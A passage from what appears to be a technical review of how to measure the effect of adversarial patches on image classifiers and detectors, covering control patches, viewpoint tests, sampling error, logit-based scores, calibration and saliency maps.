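Here $E$ is the set of conditions, $n = 500$ is the number of frames, and $f_{\emptyset,e}$ and $f_{P,e}$ are the numbers of vase detections in condition $e$ without and with patch $P$. A patch scores 1 if the detector always finds the vase without it and never with it. A negative score means the detector found the vase more often with the patch than without it.

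The white square scored 0.241. The table gives the trained patches' scores and their excess over the white square, calculated from the published counts. "Objectness" is the detector's estimate of how likely a region is to contain any object.

| Trained patch | Score | Excess over white square | Excess at 1 inch | Excess at 5–20 inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two image collections, class score and objectness | 0.536 | 0.295 | 0.776 | 0.175 |
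| ImageNet only, class score and objectness | 0.424 | 0.183 | 0.275 | 0.160 |
| ImageNet only, objectness | 0.135 | −0.106 | −0.010 | −0.130 |

The third patch scored 0.135, but covering the same area with blank white paper would have hidden the vase more often. Without that comparison, the score would look like a weak success. Blank paper scored nearly half as high as the best patch and more than half as high as the second patch.

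The conditions at one inch complicate this. Without any patch, the detector found the vase in 182 of 500 frames under the halogen bulb and in none under the LED. With the white square in place, it found the vase in nearly all of them. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero suggest that the square gave the detector useful context for an object that otherwise looked too large. These conditions lower the white square's average score. At the other four distances it scores 0.503 against 0.678 for the best patch, so blank paper accounts for about three-quarters of the effect there. More than half of the best patch's overall excess over the white square comes from the one-inch conditions, where it mostly hid a vase that the detector would have missed anyway. An evaluator therefore needs both a control patch and a test without any patch.

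The poor baseline also limits the score, so even a patch that hid the vase in every frame would have scored only 0.777. The second patch's score has another flaw because it counts detections instead of frames. In one condition, the detector reported the vase twice in nearly every frame, giving 955 detections in 500 frames. Counting each frame once would raise that patch's score from 0.424 to about 0.47.

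Lighting affected the results as much as the choice of patch. With the best patch in the centre and the vase at five inches, the detector found the vase in 20 of 500 frames under the halogen bulb and in all 500 under the LED. Testing under only one of the bulbs would have given a misleading picture of how well the patch worked.

### AdvScene: the same patch from many viewpoints

Changing the viewpoint by hand is slow, and it is hard to photograph the same view with and without a patch. Yuan and Zhang address both problems in *AdvScene*, released in May 2026. They photograph a real scene from many sides and rebuild it with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new camera positions. They optimise a patch for one view, the anchor view, then attach it to the object in the reconstruction and keep it fixed there while the camera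 moves.

To check the renderings, they printed the patches and stuck them on real objects in seven scenes, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book. They took about 305 photographs per scene, estimated the camera position for each photograph, and rendered the reconstruction from that position. The patches were targeted, and the classifier was a vision transformer. For comparison, they also pasted a flat patch onto clean renderings and warped it to fit the view, which is closer to common practice. The success rates, in per cent, were:

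| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Rendered scene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 31.7 | 57.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
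| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |
| All | All | 45.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 |

The printed patch almost never worked close up and at a steep angle, while the overlay predicted success on 60% of views. Yuan and Zhang attribute the error to the overlay still looking as it would from the front, even when the camera would see a real sticker from the side.

Yuan and Zhang report 99.30% consistency between rendered and physical results, against 93.54% for the overlay. Each figure is 100 minus the gap between the overall success rates, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Across the eight rows, the rendered rate differs from the physical one by an average of 6.3 points, and the overlay rate by 19.0. Beyond three metres, the rendering overestimates success by 15 to 17 points, and the overlay is closer to the physical result. Yuan and Zhang suspect that small errors in reconstruction or camera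 position matter more when the object occupies few pixels, and they base their main conclusions on near and medium distances. The measure also compares success rates rather than individual images, so it cannot show whether the rendered patch succeeds on the same views as the printed one.

Between one and three metres, the printed patch did best at the steepest angles, so the physical results do not simply get worse with angle. With only seven scenes, one or two objects may largely determine the results in a row, so the table is better evidence about the renderings than about angles in general.

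For larger tests, Yuan and Zhang distinguish raw success from attack gain. Raw success is the share of patched views on which the attack's goal occurs. Attack gain subtracts the share of the same views on which it occurs without the patch:

$$AG = \text{ASR}_{\text{adv}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{benign}}$$

If a classifier fails to recognise the object in 50% of steep views without a patch and 60% with one, the patch's raw success rate is 60% and its gain over the unpatched rate is 10 points. The gain is used for untargeted attacks and for attacks that hide an object from a detector, because difficult views also cause these failures without a patch.

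Attack gain removes the effect of the viewpoint but not the effect of covering part of the object, since its comparison view has no patch. The default patch covers 20% of the object, enough for even a blank square of that size to affect the classifier's output. An evaluator with a reconstructed scene could render a white square in the same place and subtract its success rate instead, which would remove both effects.

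Yuan and Zhang then rendered 2,457 views for each of 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. Targeted attacks succeeded most often near the anchor view, and their success fell sharply as the camera turned, moved around the object or changed its distance. Rolling the camera mattered less, because it leaves the visible area of the patch almost unchanged. Untargeted and hiding attacks worked over a wider range of views, though their gain also shrank. In the driving scenes the drop was lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. Larger patches succeeded more often but failed at similar distances and angles. The tests did not include shadows, weather or motion blur.

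### What an average over viewpoints hides

Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, had earlier proposed a single number for performance across poses, the mean Attack Success over Transformations:

$$\text{mAST}_\phi = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \frac{1}{\beta - \alpha} \int_\alpha^\beta S_c(\phi)\, d\phi$$

The variable $\phi$ is one property of the pose, such as the angle of the patch, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the ends of the tested range. $S_c(\phi)$ is the success rate at that pose for a patch with target class $c$, and $C$ is the set of target classes. The formula averages over poses and then over classes. It can be computed without labels if $S_c$ is the target hit rate.

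Lennon and colleagues made patches for 15 ImageNet classes and tested them on a ResNet-50, with 320 random test images for each pose. They split the classes into the five most effective targets, the middle five and the five least effective. For patches turned sideways, away from the camera, the highest average success in each group was 0.52, 0.47 and 0.09, respectively. Success drops steeply at about 60° and is zero in almost every case by 70°.

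An average cannot show such a cutoff. Over a range from −90° to 90°, a patch that always works between −60° and 60° and never outside those angles has a mean of 0.67, the same as a patch that works two-thirds of the time at every angle. A guard deciding where to put a second camera would treat these two patches very differently.

Rotation within the picture gives a more extreme case. In the most effective group, patches trained only in the upright position averaged 0.08 over all angles but succeeded nearly 100% of the time when upright. The formula gives every angle equal weight, while a real camera sees some angles far more often. If stickers in a shop usually hang straight, 0.08 badly understates the risk. Reporting the success rate at each pose reveals high rates that the average hides, and lets an owner who knows how often each pose occurs compute a suitably weighted average.

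### Why the test images must be new

A patch can overfit even without labels, because it is optimised against the classifier's outputs on particular images. The flip rate on those images measures how well the optimisation worked, but it may be a poor predictor of the flip rate on new images. A patch can also overfit to its position. Karmon and colleagues' single-image patches stopped working when shifted by one pixel, and testing them only at their original positions would have missed this.

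Yuan and Zhang optimised targeted patches for an object, such as a book, in one scene and tested them on other objects of the same category in other scenes. The success rate dropped close to the rate at which the target label appeared without any patch.

Held-out images from the original collection only partly show how well a patch will work on new footage. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* tests its patches on 331 held-out photographs and then on 999 street scenes filmed from a car. Conditional success rose from 61.9% to 80.4% against the detector RT-DETRv2 but fell from 55.2% to 15.4% against the vision-language model PaliGemma 2.

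Test images used to choose among finished patches also can't give an unbiased measure of the winner. If someone makes 20 patches that would each flip 60% of predictions in the long run, tests each on 100 images sampled the same way, and reports the best, the winner will typically score about 69% by chance alone. The same happens when an evaluator tries 20 positions and keeps the most successful one. Subtracting a control's result does not remove this bias, because the selection favoured the adversarial patch. An evaluator can avoid it by fixing the patch and the rule for placing it first, then measuring both the patch and its control on images that influenced neither choice. SentiNet, a system for detecting patch attacks, uses a similar idea when it pastes suspicious regions into other pictures.

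Splitting video by day, camera or location is safer than splitting its frames at random. Two frames taken a second apart may be almost identical, so a random split would fill the test set with near-copies of the images used to make the patch.

### How many images are enough

A flip rate is a proportion, and for independent images its approximate 95% interval is:

$$\hat{F} \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat{F}(1 - \hat{F})}{n}}$$

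With $\hat{F} = 0.60$ and $n = 500$, the margin is 1.96 × 0.022, or about 0.04, so the interval runs from 0.56 to 0.64. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The formula fails when $\hat{F}$ is near 0 or 1. For example, if none of the 500 predictions flips, it gives a margin of zero. In that case, the Wilson interval, which Hu and colleagues report with their success rates, runs from 0 to about 0.8%.

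The excess over a control has its own margin. If $b$ is the share of images that only the adversarial patch flips and $c$ the share that only the control flips, then:

$$E = b - c, \qquad \text{margin} = 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

In the earlier example $b$ is 0.42 and $c$ is 0.02, so the excess is 0.40 ± 0.046. Testing the two patches on separate sets of 500 images would give ± 0.055. Testing both on the same images is therefore more precise as well as fairer.

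These formulas assume that each image adds new information, which consecutive video frames hardly do. If every scene contributes $m$ frames and the outcomes within a scene have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of images is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

If 500 frames come from 20 scenes, with 25 frames per scene and a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same scene, they carry about as much information as 38 independent images. The margin of error around a flip rate of 0.60 then grows from 0.04 to about 0.16. If all 500 frames come from one scene, no formula can estimate the variation between scenes.

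Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's counts suggest that the correlation between frames can be close to 1. In 53 of their 80 combinations of patch and condition, detections occurred in either none or all of the 500 frames. The best patch scored 0.295 above white paper, with a margin of error of about 0.01 if all 10,000 frames per patch are treated as independent, or about 0.21 if each of the 20 conditions is treated as a single observation. Even the wider margin is too narrow, since every condition used the same vase. In their own significance tests, which they ran when comparing the two patch positions, none of the four scores differed significantly from zero. Testing more objects in more rooms would have made the estimate more reliable, but recording 5,000 frames per condition would not.

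## Scores computed from probabilities and logits

A flip rate records only whether each prediction changed. Scores computed from probabilities or logits also measure how far a patch moved the output, even when the prediction stays the same.

### Four graded scores

Let $c = f(x)$ be the clean prediction and $t$ the target class. Write $p_k$ for the probability of class $k$ on the clean picture and $q_k$ for its probability on the patched one. The margin is the clean prediction's lead, in logits, over its strongest rival:

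$$\gamma = z_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} z_k(x), \qquad \gamma' = z_c(x') - \max_{k \neq c} z_k(x')$$

The four scores for one image are:

$$\text{Fall of the clean prediction:} \quad p_c - q_c$$

$$\text{Rise of the target:} \quad q_t - p_t$$

$$\text{Margin change:} \quad \gamma - \gamma'$$

$$\text{Kullback-Leibler divergence:} \quad \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The fall in probability must be measured for the same class before and after the patch is added. It is large whenever the class predicted for the clean image loses a lot of probability, whichever classes gain it. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, point out that comparing the highest probability before and after can give a change near zero even though the predicted class has flipped. In Brown and colleagues' tabletop example, the highest probability rose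 only two points, from 97% for "banana" to 99% for "toaster", while the probability of "banana" fell by at least 96 points.

The increase in the target class's score measures only movement towards that class. A patch that scatters predictions over many other classes produces an increase of about zero, so this measure suits targeted patches.

The margin change is large when any other class's logit catches up with that of the originally predicted class. Ignoring ties, the patched margin $\gamma'$ is negative exactly when the prediction has flipped. An evaluator who sees only probabilities can still calculate this margin, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the corresponding probabilities.

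The divergence includes probability changes in all classes, even those that had no chance of being the top prediction. It is measured here in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It grows fastest when a likely class becomes very unlikely, and for the banana and the toaster it is at least 4.3 nats. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives a different number, so a report has to state the direction. If a service rounds a small probability down to zero, the divergence becomes infinite, so the evaluator needs to set a minimum probability in advance.

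*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* reports the fall in confidence in the true class at the patch position where that fall is greatest on each image. The benchmark keeps only correctly classified images, so the true class is also the clean prediction. The average falls for two patches were 0.62 and 0.71 at 50 by 50 pixels, and 0.45 and 0.48 at 10 by 10, so the small patches kept about 70% of the effect with a twenty-fifth of the area. Because these figures come from the worst position on each image, they need to be compared with results for a control patch tried at the same number of positions.

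### A flip with little movement, and movement without a flip

Two invented three-class examples show how much the graded scores can differ from the flip rate. The second class is the target when calculating the target's rise.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities without the patch | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 |
| Probabilities with the patch | 0.44, 0.51, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 |
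| Prediction flips | Yes | No |
| Fall of the clean prediction | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Rise of the target | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Margin without and with the patch | 0.11, −0.15 | 3.17, 0.32 |
| Margin change | 0.25 | 2.85 |
| Divergence (nats) | 0.008 | 0.41 |

Every graded score is higher for case B, and the divergence is more than 50 times as high, but only case A adds to the flip rate. In case A the classifier was nearly undecided before the patch was added, so almost any disturbance might have changed its prediction. In case B the patch removed nine-tenths of the predicted class's large lead, and a slightly larger patch or a dimmer picture might remove the rest.

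There is some evidence that such near misses predict later failures. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied synthetic corruptions to images that a classifier got right. They ranked the images by the average probability the classifier still gave the correct class, then checked which ones it got wrong when they were photographed from a screen or a print. Across 44 classifiers, the 20% of images with the lowest average probability contained 67% of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45% under mild print recapture. Ranking by confidence on the clean image instead found 58% and 36%. The corruptions were not patches, and selecting the images required labels, but the score itself does not, because it uses the probability of the class predicted on the clean image.

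A graded score also matters when a system acts on confidence. Suppose the shop sends every answer below 80% to a person. In case B, the patch turns an automatic answer into a referral, while in case A it changes nothing in practice because a person would have looked at both answers. Wei and colleagues count images that stay correct but drop below the threshold, which accuracy does not measure. Without labels, the shop can count images whose prediction stays the same while its confidence drops below the threshold. It has to store the clean and patched results image by image, because it cannot tell from two separate lists of confidences which images crossed the threshold.

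A graded score cannot replace the flip rate. If the class predicted on the clean image keeps more than half the probability after the patch is added, it still ranks first. Below half, the outcome depends on how the rest is divided, and with 1,000 classes a class can rank first with little more than 0.1%. Averaging makes the problem worse. Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 0.95 on each of 100 clean frames. One patch lowers this to 0.05 on 30 frames, where another class then ranks first, and doesn't affect the rest. Its average fall is 0.27 and its flip rate is 30%. A second patch lowers the probability to 0.60 on every frame, which gives a larger average fall of 0.35 but no flips. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that deliberately change a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted class.

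### How far the logits must move before the class changes

The margin does set a limit on flips. Let $\Delta = z(x') - z(x)$ be the list of changes in the logits, and $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ its length, the square root of the sum of squares. Kalita and Singh prove that a flip is possible only if

$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2} \, \lVert \Delta \rVert$$

A patch changes the prediction only if it closes the gap between the top logit and another class's logit. The smallest displacement that does this lowers the top logit and raises the second-highest by equal amounts. In the earlier three-class example, with logits of 5 for "banana", 3 for "notebook" and 1 for "toaster", the smallest gap is 2, and lowering "banana" by 1 and raising "notebook" by 1 closes it with a displacement of 1.41. A displacement of at least 1.41 is therefore necessary to change the prediction, but it is not sufficient. Raising "toaster"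 from 1 to 4.5 is a displacement of 3.5, more than twice the minimum, and the prediction is still "banana".

Kalita and Singh turn this into a test that uses only a clean image's margin. An evaluator measures $\sqrt{2} \lVert \Delta \rVert$ on a set of unlabelled calibration images, sorts the values and takes a high one as the threshold. With 199 images and a tolerated risk of 5%, the threshold is the 190th smallest value. A new image passes if its clean margin exceeds the threshold, and the chance that an image both passes and flips is at most 5%. The bound held in all 84 of their runs, which used six mild changes such as small rotations, blur and JPEG compression.

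The proof does not depend on the kind of change, so it should also cover a finished patch with a fixed placement rule, provided the new frames come from the same source as the calibration frames. It may be of limited use for patches, though, because a patch that moves the logits a long way produces a high threshold that few frames will pass. The 5% also refers to all frames, not just those that pass, so if only one frame in ten passes, half of the passing frames could still flip.

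Graded scores measure how sensitive the classifier is, but the size of the movement is a poor guide to whether the original answer was right. Among clean images with similar margins, Kalita and Singh found that it separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

### Whether the output follows the image or the perturbation

The scores so far compare two outputs for the same picture. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, add a third run, on the perturbation by itself. They give the classifier an image $a$, a perturbation $b$ and their sum $a + b$, and record the full list of logits each time. They then calculate the Pearson correlation between the list for the sum and each of the other two lists:

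$$r(u, v) = \frac{\sum_k (u_k - \bar{u})(v_k - \bar{v})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (u_k - \bar{u})^2 \, \sum_k (v_k - \bar{v})^2}}$$

A correlation of 1 means that one list is an increasing linear function of the other, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Zhang and colleagues take the input with the higher correlation to contribute more to the output.

To check this reading, they added together 1,000 random pairs of ordinary photographs and ran the sums through VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. In 445 pairs, VGG19 gave the sum the same class as one of its two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96% of the time. The two correlations averaged 0.74 and 0.27. In the other 555 pairs, VGG19 gave the sum a third class, and the averages were closer, at 0.63 and 0.33. The test therefore works well when one input clearly dominates, which happened in fewer than half of the pairs.

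On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 left the image's correlation with the output at 0.91, while the noise's own correlation with the output was low. A universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", which could change each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 255, reduced the image's correlation to near zero, well below the perturbation's. An untargeted universal perturbation also had a higher correlation than the image, but by a smaller margin. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations act as features for the network, while the images behave like noise. Their main comparisons use one randomly chosen photograph, and a supplement covers further images and networks.

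Perturbations made for a single image did not follow this pattern. The network misclassified the image even though the output still correlated more with the image than with the perturbation. The correlation depends on every class, whereas the prediction depends only on the top one, so the correlation can stay high when the prediction changes and can fall when it doesn't. When "toaster" rises from 1 to 4.5 in the three-class example, "banana" stays on top, but the correlation between the old and new logits is only 0.24.

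The same statistic gave some indication of which perturbations would transfer between networks. Among five networks, correlations were highest between VGG16 and VGG19, at 0.48 and 0.55 in the two directions. Perturbations also transferred best between these two, with fooling rates of about 83%, compared with at most 60% for any other pair.

All of this concerns faint noise added to the whole image, so using the test on patches requires several decisions, the hardest of which is what background to show the patch on alone. A classifier produces logits for a grey or black canvas even without a patch, so its output may reflect the canvas as much as the patch. Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they made perturbations using white images or Gaussian noise as backgrounds instead of photographs, which hints that a blank background is not neutral. Averaging the logits over many unrelated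 photographs, with the patch at the same size and position in each, would reduce the influence of any one background.

"The image alone" can also mean either the clean picture, including the pixels the patch will hide, or the picture with a control patch covering those pixels. Using the control patch keeps the effect of covering out of the comparison. Frames from one shop resemble each other, so two unrelated frames may already have a correlation of, say, 0.5. If the patched frame's correlation with its own clean version is no higher than that, little of the specific image remains.

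### Success rate and score shift on infrared images

In an experiment with real patches, the frequency and size of the effect diverged. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) test universal patches against infrared vision-language models, which link thermal pictures to text. The classifiers among them choose whichever of 80 class names fits a picture best. The main test uses 300 pictures of people, and an attack succeeds if the model reports anything other than "person". The researchers kept only pictures for which the model gave "person" more than half the probability, so "person" was always the clean prediction and the success rate is a flip rate.

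Two further measures describe how far the logits moved, averaged over the successful images only. For each of these, let $c^*$ be the class that wins with the patch:

$$\text{Rise of the winner:} \quad z_{c^*}(x') - z_{c^*}(x)$$

$$\text{Final lead:} \quad z_{c^*}(x') - z_{\text{person}}(x')$$

The final lead is the patched margin $\gamma'$ with its sign reversed. The researchers made one patch from each of five infrared collections and tested all five on pictures from Infrared-COCO, with a classifier based on OpenAI's CLIP:

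| Collection used to make the patch | Success rate (%) | Rise of the winner | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared-COCO | 94.33 | 30.80 | 34.86 |
| M3FD | 86.27 | 36.09 | 35.74 |
| LLVIP | 81.70 | 37.30 | 38.96 |
| FLIR ADAS | 81.70 | 34.21 | 36.80 |
| LSOTB-TIR | 81.05 | 45.25 | 40.31 |

The patch that succeeded most often has the smallest value on both shift measures, and the one that succeeded least often has the largest. Averaging over successes alone can produce this reversal. A patch that also succeeds on difficult images probably does so by a narrow margin on many of them, which lowers its average. A weaker patch fails on those images, so its average excludes them.

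Including the failures could change the ranking. When an attack fails, "person" is still ahead and the lead is negative, so the average lead over all images is at most the success rate times the published figure. This upper limit is 32.9 for the Infrared-COCO patch and 32.7 for the LSOTB-TIR patch. The LSOTB-TIR patch may fall further below its limit because it fails on about 19% of images, compared with about 6% for the Infrared-COCO patch, but the published averages are not enough to tell. An evaluator who keeps the logits for every image can avoid this problem by reporting the shift over all images, and separately for those that flipped and those that did not.

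The two shift measures can also disagree. In a comparison of object categories, patches for cars succeeded on 61% of pictures and patches for bicycles on 56%. The winning class rose more for bicycles (95.12 against 92.32), but its final lead was greater for cars (50.87 against 44.62). The absolute values may be unreliable, because that comparison repeats the result for people with the same success rate (94.33%) and the same definitions but reports shifts of 98.75 and 69.32 instead of 30.80 and 34.86. The reversal in the table at least uses figures from a single set of tests.

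### Calibration and saturation

The main objection to probability scores is that the probabilities are partly arbitrary. Many networks are poorly calibrated, so their confidence does not match how often they are right. Dividing all logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax changes the probabilities but not the order of the classes. Two classifiers that differ only in temperature therefore make identical predictions and have identical flip rates, but the same patch will get different probability scores on each.

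Probabilities also saturate near 1. With two classes, a patch that cuts the top class's lead from 12 logits to 6 lowers its probability by 0.0025, from 0.99999 to 0.9975. Cutting the lead from 1 to 0 lowers it by 0.23. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 6 changes the first drop to 0.15 and the second to 0.04. The temperature therefore determines which effect counts as larger, even though it doesn't change which class the classifier predicts.

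Trained models show the same effect. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports the average confidence of text classifiers in their top-ranked class. The ordinary model averaged 97.08% on clean texts and 86.04% on attacked ones, a drop of about 11 points. An over-confident version averaged 99.98% and 99.95%, a drop of 0.03 points. Recalibrating that version brought the gap back, with averages of 90.36% and 75.88%. Recalibration did not help another version whose confidence was almost exactly 50% on both kinds of text.

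The average fall in confidence is most misleading when comparing ordinary networks with those trained to resist attacks. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 attack-resistant networks with ordinarily trained counterparts and found the resistant ones generally less confident, even on clean images. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes two training methods that trade confidence for robustness. A network that starts at 60% confidence can lose at most 60 points, so part of a smaller average fall may reflect a lower starting point rather than greater resistance.

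Temperature scaling is the usual way to correct miscalibration. It chooses $T$ so that confidence matches accuracy on a labelled set, which an evaluator might have from before deployment. But a temperature fitted to clean images may not suit patched ones. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* that attacks can significantly harm calibration. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021), the average gap between confidence and accuracy reached 49.63 points for an ordinary classifier on images altered by faint noise.

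Margins avoid saturation. A final lead of 35 logits, as in the infrared tests, leaves "person" with a probability below $10^{-15}$, and at 40 logits it is smaller still. Both would appear as 0.00% in any table of probabilities, while the margins remain distinct. Margins still depend on the temperature, however, since halving $T$ doubles them all. Dividing the margin change by the clean margin removes this dependence:

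$$\text{Relative margin loss} = \frac{\gamma - \gamma'}{\gamma}$$

This ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the prediction flips. It is 2.4 in case A and 0.90 in case B, so it ranks them in the same order as the flip rate, while also showing how close case B came to flipping. The ratio becomes enormous when the clean margin is near zero, so the median is a safer summary than the mean. Reporting the whole distribution is better still, because the share of images above 1 is the flip rate and those just below 1 are near misses. The logit correlation does not depend on temperature either. It can also be computed from log-probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit does not change it.

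These remedies make scores on one classifier more trustworthy, but a relative loss of 0.9 still doesn't necessarily mean the same thing on two networks, because their margins may respond differently to other disturbances. Comparing each patch with a control on the same network is safer than comparing raw scores across networks.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier's confidence on patched frames might also be used to estimate how many of its answers are still right. *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* (2023) summarises two simple methods, one based on average confidence and the other on the difference in average confidence between two sets of images. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that estimates accuracy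 as the share of images above a confidence threshold, which is chosen so that this share matches the accuracy on old labelled images. On corrupted images, reproduced test sets and other natural changes, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Confident errors caused by a patch can greatly inflate this estimate. The classifier in the earlier example gets 800 of 1,000 images right without a patch and 360 right with it. If all 300 of its "toaster" answers are wrong, and only these and the 360 correct answers lie above the threshold, the method estimates an accuracy of 66%. The true accuracy is 36%, so the estimate is too high by 30 percentage points, which equals the target hit rate.

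Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of change, so each method relies on some assumption about how the new images differ from the old. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the common assumption that the relation between images and their labels stays the same while some kinds of image become more frequent. An evaluator can then give more weight to the old labelled images that resemble the new ones. The relation might well hold for a patch, since a banana beside a sticker is still a banana. But reweighting also requires old images that resemble the new ones, and a set collected before the patch existed has no patched images.

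Evidence from other attacks supports the same conclusion. Grabinski and colleagues found that under a strong noise attack, ordinary networks were on average more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Kalita and Singh used confidence to tell clean images from attacked ones and obtained a score of 0.37, which means that in a random pair of one clean and one attacked image, the attacked image had the higher confidence about 63% of the time. *Aries* (2022), which presents a label-free accuracy estimator based on distances to the classifier's decision boundaries, lists adversarial attacks among its limitations and calls them a concern for all such methods. Garg and colleagues did not test attacks, and both experiments above used noise over the whole image. The argument that patches pose the same danger is therefore well supported, but none of these studies measured how large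 that danger is.

The flip rate can at least show that an estimate is impossible. In the example, 800 of the 1,000 predictions were correct in the clean run, and the patch changed 600 of the 1,000. The patched accuracy must therefore lie between 20% and 60%, whatever the confidences are, so the estimate of 66% is too high.

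## How saliency measures score a patch

A saliency map scores how much each region of an image influences a chosen output, such as "toaster". An evaluator who knows where the patch is can add up the scores inside it and compare the sum with the rest of the map. Flip rates and graded scores measure how a patch changes the output, but not which part of the image the new output depends on. For example, if a classifier labels a shelf with a sticker on it "toaster", the cause may be the sticker or a chrome kettle beside it.

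The evaluator computes each saliency map for a chosen class, either the one the classifier predicts or the patch's target class, so no true label is needed. Input gradients and Grad-CAM, two standard kinds of map, require access to the network's internals, whereas occlusion and random masking use only its outputs.

### Maps made from gradients

An input gradient measures how strongly a class score reacts to a small change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute it in three steps. They run the network on the picture, work backwards through it to find the derivative of the class's logit with respect to every pixel value, and keep the largest absolute derivative among each pixel's colour channels:

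$$S_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

Here $x_{ijk}$ is the value of colour channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$. Near the given picture, the logit is roughly a linear function of the pixel values, and these derivatives are its coefficients.

The approximation holds only for small changes, and removing a patch is a large one. If the patch has pushed the target's score onto a plateau, slight changes to the patch's pixels barely affect the score. The gradients inside the patch can then be small even though covering it would change the classifier's answer.

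Gradient maps also tend to be noisy, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out. *Jujutsu* (2021), a defence that searches these maps for patches, first applies SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the picture. *Jujutsu* then replaces each value with the average of the values around it. Without this second step, the highest value could lie on an ordinary feature of the picture, and the search would miss the patch.

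Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. A convolutional network turns the picture into stacks of feature maps, which are small grids that record where in the picture each learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine the feature maps of the last convolutional layer according to their effect on the chosen class:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L_{ij}^c = \max\Big(0, \; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k\Big)$$

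$A_{ij}^k$ is the value of feature map $k$ at one of its $Z$ grid positions. The first formula averages the gradients over each feature map to get that map's weight. The second adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues want only evidence for the class. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the picture.

For VGG16, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell spans 16 pixels on a picture 224 pixels wide. A patch 50 pixels wide covers about three cells in each direction. Enlarging the grid to the size of the picture spreads some of the patch's saliency beyond its edges, which matters most for small patches.

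### Maps made from outputs alone

Occlusion is the most direct method. The evaluator covers one region, runs the classifier again, and records how far the probability of the chosen class falls. Selvaraju and colleagues trace the idea to Zeiler and Fergus. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) map a whole picture by sliding a 64-by-64-pixel window across it in steps of 8 pixels, which gives 441 positions on a 224-by-224-pixel picture.

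Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, RISE, hides many regions at once:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the picture, with gradual transitions between cells, and crop it at a random offset.
3. Multiply the picture by this mask, which dims some regions to black and leaves others visible.
4. Run the classifier and record the probability of the chosen class.
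5. Repeat with thousands of masks, and average the masks with these probabilities as weights.

With $N$ masks $M_n$ and $f_c$ for the probability of class $c$, the value at pixel $i$ is:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f_c(x \cdot M_n) \, M_n(i)$$

This estimates the average probability of the class when pixel $i$ is visible. The resulting maps are smooth, but Petsiuk and colleagues show maps with background noise, which they attribute partly to using a limited number of masks. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of such methods, nevertheless describes the maps as noise-free.

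| Map | Access needed | Work per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Gradients | One run forwards and one backwards |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and internal activations | One run forwards and part of one backwards |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | 442 runs with the window described above, including one with nothing covered |
| RISE | Outputs only | 4,000 runs for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50 in Petsiuk and colleagues' tests |

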